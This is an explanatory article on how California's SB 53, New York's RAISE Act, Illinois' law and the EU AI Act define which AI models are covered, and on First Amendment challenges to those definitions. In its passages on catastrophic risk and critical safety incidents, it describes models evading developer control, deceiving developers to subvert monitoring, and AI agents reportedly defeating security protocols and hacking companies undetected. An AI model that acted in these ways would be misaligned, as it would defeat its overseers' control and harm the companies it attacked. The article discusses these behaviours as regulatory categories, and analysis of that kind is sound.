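# How California, New York and EU law define which AI models are dangerous enough to regulate, and how exposed those definitions are to free speech challenge

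## What did Sorrell v. IMS Health decide, and how could it reach an AI safety law?

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risk, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. The European Union's AI Act places its own duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

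Each of these laws contains two kinds of test. A coverage trigger decides which models or developers the law applies to. California and New York start with computing power, defining a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A duty trigger decides what a covered developer must assess, publish or report, and is worded in terms of what a model can do and how much harm could follow. Either kind of test is a capability trigger when it depends on a model's abilities.

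How legislators separate dangerous models from ordinary ones has constitutional consequences in the United States, because much of what a language model can do consists of supplying information. A developer could argue that a law presented as product safety in fact regulates information because of its content, so courts must review it more strictly than rules for cars or boilers. The main authority for this relabelling argument is *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision about pharmacy records. The US Constitution does not bind the EU, so the argument does not apply to the AI Act itself, but an American legislature that borrowed the Act's wording would have to defend it against the same challenge.

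### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment bars the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not restrict private companies, but they can sue under it. Besides outright bans, laws that burden speech financially can violate it, and so can laws that compel speech, for instance by requiring a disclosure.

A free speech challenge depends heavily on how the law picks out the speech it affects. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, defines a content-based law as one that regulates speech because of its subject matter, topic or substantive message. A ban on posters about elections is an example. A content-neutral law depends on some other feature of the speech, such as its time, place or manner. A limit on loudspeakers after ten at night would be content-neutral. Judges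 trust viewpoint-based laws least. These are content-based laws that favour one opinion on a subject over another. A speaker-based law burdens some speakers and spares others who say the same thing.

A neutrally worded law can still be unconstitutional, because a court may also consider why the legislature passed it. In *Sorrell*, Justice Anthony Kennedy gave the hypothetical example of a government that requires two years' notice for parade permits in order to frustrate an upcoming demonstration. That rule would be unconstitutional even though it mentions no message or speaker.

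How a court classifies a law largely determines what the government must prove to defend it. Four tests matter for AI laws. The descriptions of the stricter three are based on Sokhansanj and Arnold.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws, by default | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive. |
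| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The interest is substantial, and the law directly advances it without going further than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* review | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws survive. |
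| Rational basis | Ordinary economic regulation, and speech outside constitutional protection, such as obscenity | The legislature had a rational ground for acting. |

Heightened scrutiny is the collective name for review stricter than rational basis, and it includes both intermediate and strict scrutiny.

Laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally do not fit neatly into the table. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, a 2025 case on age checks for websites with sexual content, the Supreme Court placed incidental burdens under intermediate scrutiny. But the Congressional Research Service finds that the Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to such laws and sometimes a standard close to rational basis. The classification of a law therefore matters to an AI developer both for avoiding rational basis review and for moving from intermediate to strict scrutiny.

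### The Vermont law

Drug manufacturers send salespeople, called detailers, to doctors' offices to promote their products, usually brand-name drugs still under patent. Knowing what each doctor prescribes helps detailers choose whom to visit and tailor the pitch. Pharmacies receive this information with every prescription, and many sold it to "data miners", firms that compiled reports on doctors' prescribing and leased them to the manufacturers.

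In 2007 Vermont passed the Prescription Confidentiality Law to stop this. Pharmacies, health insurers and similar entities could not sell records that identified the prescriber, or let anyone use them to market a drug, unless the doctor consented. Manufacturers and their marketers could not use the information for marketing either. The statute defined marketing to include any activity "used to influence sales or the market share" of a prescription drug.

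The law made an exception for health care research, so a university researcher could buy records that a detailer could not. Holders could also release the data for enforcing insurers' lists of preferred drugs, sending patients educational messages about treatment options, law enforcement, and other purposes the law provided for.

The legislature also wrote its reasons into the act. It found that drug marketing often worked against the state's own aims, and that doctors tended to hear only one side of the debate about drugs because brand-name companies spent so heavily on promotion. It also found that doctors had no time to do their own research and relied on incomplete and biased information from detailers. According to the findings, costs rose, and new drugs came into wide use before the profession had seen how they performed against older ones. The act also funded a state program to teach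 doctors about cheaper treatments.

Data miners and a manufacturers' association sued. They lost at trial but won in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Vermont. The First Circuit had meanwhile upheld Maine and New Hampshire laws that were functionally identical to Vermont's, treating them as restrictions on conduct rather than speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011). The Supreme Court took the case to resolve the split.

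### The decision

The Court struck the provision down by six votes to three. Kennedy wrote for the majority that the provision, by its terms, burdened speech with a particular content, marketing, and particular speakers, the manufacturers. Others could obtain and use the same records, even to argue against brand-name drugs. The trial record supported this reading, because manufacturers were practically the data miners' only paying customers. The legislature's findings removed any remaining doubt by showing that Vermont had singled out detailers because of what they told doctors. Kennedy concluded that the law, in practice, discriminated by viewpoint.

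Vermont argued for a less demanding test on the ground that the law merely regulated commerce. Kennedy answered that a law directed at certain content and particular speakers has more than an incidental effect on speech. Vermont also argued that pharmacies held the records only because the law required it, so the state was controlling access to something like government information. Kennedy replied that the records were in private hands, and that a rule about how private holders may use or share information affects a right to speak.

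The dispute most relevant to AI was whether handling data is speech or conduct. Vermont argued that selling, transferring and using records is conduct. The First Circuit had taken the same view, calling the records a commodity entitled to no more protection than beef jerky. Kennedy replied that under the Court's precedents "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", citing cases on beer labels and credit reports. He saw "a strong argument" that prescriber records are speech too.

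That passage did not decide whether the records themselves were speech. Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, and Kennedy declined to rule on the request because the statute would fail "even assuming" that the records were a mere commodity. He compared it to a law that prohibits trade magazines from buying ink, which would burden what the magazines publish even though ink is a commodity. The majority therefore neither accepted the view that the records were a commodity like beef jerky nor held that every body of data is speech. It relied on the burden the statute placed on the detailers' own speech to doctors.

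Vermont could still try to justify the law under heightened scrutiny. Its privacy defence failed because pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone for almost any purpose except marketing. Its public health defence was that making detailers less persuasive would lower costs and improve prescribing. Kennedy rejected it, holding that a state cannot justify a content-based burden by fearing that people will make bad decisions when given truthful information. Moreover, doctors are an expert audience, and some in Vermont had testified that they found detailing helpful.

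### The limits the Court left

Rules on commerce or conduct may still burden speech incidentally. Kennedy gave three examples: a ban on race-based hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, an ordinance against outdoor fires may prevent flag burning, and antitrust law can prohibit agreements even though people make them in words. He also noted that states have more room to regulate commercial speech when protecting consumers from fraud or similar harms, but Vermont had never contended that detailing was false or misleading.

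A broader privacy statute might have fared better. The Court said it would have faced "quite a different case" if Vermont had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as the federal health privacy law does. Exceptions that make a law less burdensome also create distinctions that a challenger can attack, so a sweeping prohibition may be easier to defend than a targeted one. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that the majority's alternative would restrict more information than the law the Court struck down.

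Writing for the majority, Kennedy also did not choose between the commercial speech test and a stricter form of review, because he concluded that the outcome was the same under either. For the same reason, he did not decide whether all the affected speech was commercial. A developer can cite *Sorrell* to show that heightened scrutiny applied to Vermont's law, but the case is much less useful for determining how strict that scrutiny should be for other laws.

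Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, would have used the lenient standard for economic regulation. He wrote that Vermont's law affected expression only by depriving companies of data that could sharpen a sales message, and that the data existed only because government rules made pharmacies collect it. More broadly, he objected that the majority's categories describe nearly all regulation. Electricity regulators oversee what companies say about electricity but not about other subjects. The Food and Drug Administration controls the labels of drugs but not of furniture, and it restricts what a manufacturer, but not an independent researcher, may tell doctors about unapproved uses of a drug. If content-based and speaker-based features were enough for heightened scrutiny, he argued, judges would second-guess economic policy as they did in the era of *Lochner v. New York*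 (1905). Breyer added that Vermont's law would pass *Central Hudson* anyway.

His examples remain the best reply to a loose reading of *Sorrell*, but they do not refute the majority's actual reasoning, which relied heavily on evidence that Vermont had taken one side in an argument about drugs and hindered the other.

The Court returned to the line between conduct and speech in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and it defended the ban as a regulation of treatment. The justices held 8–1 that, as applied to Kaley Chiles, a counselor who used only conversation, the law regulated speech by viewpoint, and that calling the speech "treatment" could not turn it into conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion also narrowed the idea of an incidental burden. Even if a law mostly addresses conduct,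 its burden on speech is incidental only if the law restricts speech solely because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct solely for reasons unrelated to its content. Gorsuch illustrated the second category with *Sorrell*'s example of a ban on outdoor fires.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, reads *Chiles* as the end of a "labeling game" in which states pass off speech rules as conduct rules. After the decision, a state's description of its own law is indeed almost no defence. But Chiles, the plaintiff, only talked, while an AI developer also builds and operates a machine. Kagan also wrote, in a concurrence that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would have raised a harder question, because the Court has often relaxed its review where it saw no realistic possibility that the government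 was suppressing ideas. Kagan had dissented in *Sorrell*, but Sotomayor had joined its majority, so this caution does not simply continue the earlier dissent. Vermont and Colorado had both taken sides in a debate, which makes a safety law that takes no side quite different from either case.

### The relabelling argument, premise by premise

Applied to an AI law, the argument runs as follows:

1. What the law regulates is information.
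2. The law selects that information by what it conveys.
3. The law burdens some speakers and spares others.
4. Heightened scrutiny therefore applies.

A developer can argue in two ways that the law regulates information. It can rely on Kennedy's statement about creating and disseminating information and argue that the regulated thing is itself speech. Or it can use the ink argument, conceding that the thing is a commodity but arguing that somebody needs it in order to speak. The ink argument avoids the hard question of what a model is, but the developer would have to identify speech that the law burdens and a speaker comparable to the detailers in Sorrell, whether itself or its customers. The detailers had a message for doctors, and Vermont withheld the material for it because of that message.

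To show that a law selects by content, a challenger needs evidence that the legislature drew its line because of subject matter or message. In *Sorrell*, the statute's wording, practical effect and declared purpose all provided that evidence. The text of a statute that defines models by the number of operations used to train them provides little. A statute that singles out models able to explain how to make a weapon provides more, since an explanation is dangerous because of what it conveys. The developer can also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case that Gorsuch relied on in *Chiles*. The government had described a ban on material support for terrorist groups as a conduct rule, but the Court treated it as content-based where it covered training and expert advice, though it upheld the ban. The state's best answer is that its law applies because of what a system can bring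 about, whatever the subject under discussion. That answer is more convincing for a model that can carry out a cyberattack than for one that can only describe it.

To establish the premise about speakers, a challenger must show more than that a law covers some firms and omits others, because every regulation does that, as Breyer's examples show. Kennedy did cite an earlier decision against a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper as an example of a speaker-based burden. But Vermont burdened manufacturers because of what their detailers said. A revenue threshold that exempts small AI companies would help a challenger if it tracked what those companies' models output, and much less if it tracked only the ability to pay for compliance. A challenger may not need this premise at all, since under the general rule in *Chiles*, a content-based restriction attracts strict scrutiny whether or not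 it also discriminates among speakers.

Heightened scrutiny applies only if no exception does. The state will argue that any burden on speech is incidental to a rule about conduct, or that the law merely requires factual commercial disclosures and should be reviewed under *Zauderer*. Even if the developer wins on all these points, the law could still survive the stricter test. Vermont's law failed that test partly because the harm the state feared came from doctors being persuaded by sales pitches. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen doesn't need persuading, so Kennedy's objection to withholding information from people for their own good has less force there.

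### Three things an AI law may burden

An AI law can burden a model's training and weights, its outputs, or the developer's own statements. One statute can involve all three. It might count training operations to decide who is covered, define risk by what the model's outputs could help a user do, and require the developer to publish a report. A court would have to test the premises separately for each provision.

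Training is a computation over large collections of data that produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A developer who objects to a rule at this stage must show either that the computation or the resulting file is speech or, as with ink, that the rule burdens some identifiable person's later speech. It is also hard to show that the rule selects by content, because the total number of arithmetic operations does not depend on what the data were about.

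Outputs are the text, images and code that a model produces when someone uses it. A written explanation of a chemical process is information even if a model wrote it. It is less clear whose rights are at stake, since the developer did not compose the particular answer and the user who asked for it is usually not the plaintiff. *Sorrell* offers some help, because the data miners and manufacturers could challenge limits on records that pharmacies held on the ground that those limits burdened their own speech. Some outputs are harder to classify as information. When a model works as an agent, its output may be a command that moves money or shuts down a server, and a state could regulate the result without regard to any message.

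The developer's own statements include safety frameworks, test results and incident reports. A government that compels a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, so no analogy to ink is needed and the dispute is over which test applies. But *Sorrell* is a less exact precedent for these statements than for the other objects of regulation. Vermont's law restricted the use of information and, as Breyer pointed out, did not require anyone to say anything. The 2007 act originally required detailers to tell doctors about alternative treatments, which would have raised the question of compelled speech, but the legislature repealed that duty and the Court never ruled on it.

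Litigants still cite *Sorrell* in disclosure disputes. A July 22, 2026 brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, an appeal over a California law that requires disclosure of training data, lists it among its authorities. A broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

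## What triggers duties under the California and New York laws?

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the number of operations used in training determines whether a developer is covered, and the developer's revenue determines whether it has heavier duties. Dangerous capabilities and large-scale harm appear only in the definitions that determine what covered developers must assess, publish or report. A challenger would look for content-based wording in those definitions.

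California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. New York adopted the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) the same year, then replaced its operative text with wording taken largely from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Who comes under the laws

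SB 53 uses four definitions to establish what it covers. The legislative archive AGORA reproduces the law's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A "foundation model", the statutory term for a general-purpose model, must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. These conditions concern how broad a model's capabilities are, not how dangerous they are. A specialised protein-design model trained only on biological sequences would probably fall outside the law, however much computing power went into it and however useful it was to someone making a pathogen.

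A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data), reinforcement learning (adjusting a model by rewarding outputs that score well) or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

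A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. Because the definition includes intended use, the law can apply from the first day of a large training run, before the developer can know what the finished model will be able to do.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any source counts, so a carmaker that trained a large enough model would include its car sales.

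New York's definitions are the same as California's. Section 1420(9)(b) of the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) uses California's wording to count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither state makes coverage depend on a test for dangerous abilities.

Both laws are less clear about a company that builds on somebody else's model. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second firm fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total exceeds the threshold, so the result may count as a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second firm itself used only 2 × 10^25 operations. If only a firm's own computing counts, the model has no frontier developer. A court could instead attribute the original run to the second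 firm, since the statutes include that run in the model's total.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties that concern danger depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 it has four elements. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must arise from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, and that activity must materially contribute to the harm. The harm must be large: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property losses and damage above $1 billion. Finally, all of it must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

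1. It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes theft by false pretense.
3. It evades the control of its frontier developer or user.

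The definition excludes some serious harms. If a model helped a thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The second item applies only when the model acts without meaningful supervision, so it does not cover a break-in in which a hacker closely directs the model. The weapons item has no such condition and covers help given to a person who is in charge throughout. SB 53 does not define "expert-level assistance" or "cyberattack", so developers, and eventually courts, must decide how good the advice must be and how serious the intrusion must be.

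The legislature then excluded three sources of risk:

1. Information in a frontier model's output that the public could already find elsewhere in much the same form, as long as that other source is not itself a foundation model.
2. Anything the federal government lawfully does.
3. Harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

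Under a separate section, a loss of equity value is not property damage, so a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

The exclusion for public information requires comparing the model's answers with what is already in textbooks, journals and websites. An answer that only repeats a published paper does not create a catastrophic risk under the definition, however alarming its subject. The exclusion does not cover an answer that is otherwise available only from another company's foundation model. The exclusion is also the only part of the definition that expressly refers to information, which makes it an obvious provision for a developer to cite when arguing that the law regulates content.

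### What counts as a critical safety incident

Incident reports have their own trigger. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
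4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The threshold of more than 50 casualties does not apply to theft of model weights or loss of control, where one injury is enough. Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage, but a developer must report it only if it can be connected to increased catastrophic risk.

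Under these conditions, a developer need not report a loss of control if its model breaks out of a test environment and into another company's servers without injuring anyone. It would have to report the incident only if the damage passed the catastrophic threshold or the model's deception met the test in the fourth item. California Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued on September 18 after revelations that AI agents had defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked the state's Government Operations Agency to consider a wider definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

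SB 53 defines both terms again, differently, in its chapter protecting employees who report dangers. These definitions cover all foundation models, not only frontier models, and a theft of weights qualifies even if it causes only property damage. An employee of a frontier developer may therefore be protected for raising a danger that the company has no duty to report to the state.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

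The part of SB 53 that imposes publishing and reporting duties mentions a model's capabilities only once. Every large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Under section 22757.12(a)(2), the framework must describe how the developer approaches defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a frontier model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers.

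This is a capability trigger, but the legislature let companies define it. One developer might set its first threshold where a model helps a beginner complete a step in growing a pathogen, and another might wait until a model can guide the whole process. SB 53 does not require either developer to get the state's approval. Each company must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so outsiders can compare its threshold with them, but the act does not require a particular benchmark or score.

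Much of what the law then requires depends on the threshold the developer sets. Under section 22757.12(a)(3), the framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards based on the results of its capability assessments. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may revise the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

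A private standard becomes enforceable once a company adopts it. SB 53 itself does not prohibit releasing a model that crosses a threshold. The company's framework must cover how it reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy, but the company would be bound to withhold a model only if it had written that commitment into the framework.

### Where New York differs

The amended RAISE Act copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the three kinds of incident and the three exclusions. It also has the same list of critical safety incidents and the same clause on developers' own capability thresholds. The two laws differ mostly in what happens after a trigger applies.

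| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably |
| Link to the state | None stated in the definitions | The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
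| Exempt institutions | None named | Accredited New York colleges and universities, as far as they do academic research on AI models, and the Empire AI research consortium |
| Registration | None | Large frontier developers file a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
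| Rulemaking | Limited to recognising equivalent federal incident-reporting standards | A new office in the Department of Financial Services may issue rules and consider further reporting or publication duties |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's registration rule is the closest either law comes to a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe. The university exemption resembles the research exception in Vermont's prescription law, although it applies to particular institutions rather than to a particular purpose.

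The two laws' legislative findings also differ, which could matter because the Court in *Sorrell* relied on Vermont's findings. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in its findings, and stated that it aimed not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. The New York State Senate's text refers only to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" and leaves out the passage about smaller companies. A challenger would therefore find less about legislative purpose in New York's findings, even though the operative definitions are the same.

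### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the $500 million revenue line. It also repeats the three kinds of catastrophic incident, the three exclusions and the four kinds of critical safety incident. Its definition of a frontier developer differs slightly, covering someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the necessary computing power, without mentioning computing power the person intends to use. The framework duty begins in 2028, when large developers must also start hiring independent auditors every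 year. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three states and considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

### A worked example

Take a developer with no affiliates that earned $300 million last year. It spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the initial run over a large body of data, and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It offers the resulting general-purpose model to customers in both California and New York. The total is:

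7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Pretraining alone leaves the model 30 percent below the threshold. The model crosses it three quarters of the way through reinforcement learning, when that stage has used 3 × 10^25 operations. If the company planned both stages from the start, it became a frontier developer when pretraining began, because the operations it intended to use also count.

The table shows its main duties at that revenue and what would change if it earned $600 million, once New York's law is in force.

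| Duty or consequence | $300 million | $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing the model, with its intended uses, languages and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and also about compliance with its framework |
| Publish and follow a framework, including capability thresholds | No | Yes |
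| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| File New York's disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | No | Yes |
| Face the acts' civil penalties for breaching these duties | No | Yes |

At $300 million, the company does not have to assess its model for catastrophic risk under either law. The definition still matters if the company chooses to make statements about such risks, or if one causes harm, which is a reportable incident. Failing to report an incident would break the law, but the civil penalties in both acts name only large frontier developers. In California, the company's employees responsible for safety could still sue if it retaliated against them for protected reports.

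If the company's revenue rises to $600 million, it must set thresholds for the model's capabilities and publish what it finds, even though the model has not changed. Both statutes use the preceding year's revenue, so a company that first reaches $600 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. The heavier duties could apply sooner if the company has a corporate parent, because the parent's revenue also counts. If the company earned $300 million and its parent earned another $250 million, the group's revenue of $550 million would already be enough.

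### How capability language moved out of the coverage test

California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, reached Newsom in 2024. The version described in a California State Assembly analysis covered models based on both computing power and a training cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A state body could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027. A later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, gave that power to the Government Operations Agency and added a $10 million cost requirement for fine-tuned models.

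Early drafts of SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability" for a model's capacity to enable listed harms such as mass casualties from a weapon. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that its solution was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 grew out of their June 2025 report. The Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

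SB 53 at first defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, late amendments folded that definition into "catastrophic risk". A listed capability therefore triggers duties only if there is also a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the required scale. The amendments changed the structure more than the subject matter, because the definition still includes expert-level help with weapons as something a model might do in an incident.

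In the same round of amendments, legislators also removed models below the computing threshold from the bill and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They added the exclusions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and losses in equity value, and took away the attorney general's power to redefine covered developers by regulation. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis from the California Legislature.

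New York's law changed more before reaching its present text. The original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Its central term was "critical harm", which the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, a plain-language overview from 2025, defines as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The final law lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people.

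The original bill prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model whose deployment carried an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Finding a breach would have required deciding how dangerous the model was. The 2026 amendments repealed the whole article and did not restore this prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

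### California's review of its definitions

California has an annual review in place of the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review whom the law covers and recommend any changes to what counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer or a large one. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to change the definitions. The review does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

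The department does not appear to have issued its recommendations by early December 2026. It took public comments until June 1 (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), and the state's list of required agency reports showed no filing as of August (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). In *Trust but Verify*, a November report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also treat which companies the law should cover as an open question, and count it among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

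The statutory criteria for the review favour numerical thresholds like the current ones. The department must consider whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes. A threshold based on measured capabilities would make it hard for people to know in advance whether the law applies, since nobody can test a model before it exists. But the department must also aim for a definition that captures models at the frontier, and a threshold of 10^26 operations may stop capturing them as training methods change.

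On November 18, 2026, Newsom released a separate set of recommendations, requested in September, that would go much further. They include state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, wider incident reporting and authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model being able to design its own successor without human input. SB 53's triggers remain as enacted. If the legislature adopted the cap, a specific capability would become a ground for limiting development and use, whereas SB 53 now lets developers choose the capability thresholds.

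## What makes a model a "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act goes further than the California and New York laws because a model's capability can itself bring it under the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The test for coverage ranks a model's capability against that of other models and does not mention subjects such as biology or hacking. The Act addresses subject matter in the harms that a covered developer must then assess, which range much more widely than those in the American laws.

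The Act applies to "providers", meaning people or companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. An American developer that sells access to its model in Europe is therefore a provider, whatever its revenue.

### Capability by rank

The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page build on one another. A "general-purpose AI model" displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many downstream products. The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the Act, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 operations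 solely to transcribe speech meets both conditions, but the Commission would exclude it because its range of tasks is so narrow.

"High-impact capabilities" are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Suppose the best models solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems. A new model's score of 90 percent is then evidence that it has high-impact capabilities. If the best models solve 98 percent a year later, the same score from a model released then is weaker evidence. The European Commission accepts this consequence and expects the required level to change as capabilities increase.

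A "systemic risk" must be specific to models' high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

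Article 51(1), on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, gives two routes into the class of models with systemic risk:

1. The model has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks (standard tests that allow models to be compared).
2. The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act.

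The first route does not require the Commission to show that the model is likely to hurt anyone. The reason, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting them. Recitals are the Act's introductory paragraphs, which are not binding but help courts interpret its articles. The definition of systemic risk matters mainly after a model is classified, when the provider contests the classification or has to assess and reduce the risks.

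Because ranking models is difficult, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material made by another model. The recital calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and adds that people may understand a model's full range of abilities only after its release.

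The approximation also has practical limits. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to estimate computation for complex model designs and to verify training runs that a developer does not declare. A developer can calculate its own total, but the Act does not specify exactly where the top class begins. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, making systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

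### The Annex XIII criteria

When the Commission considers designating a model by the second route, it must take seven criteria into account.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model | Input |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data set | Input |
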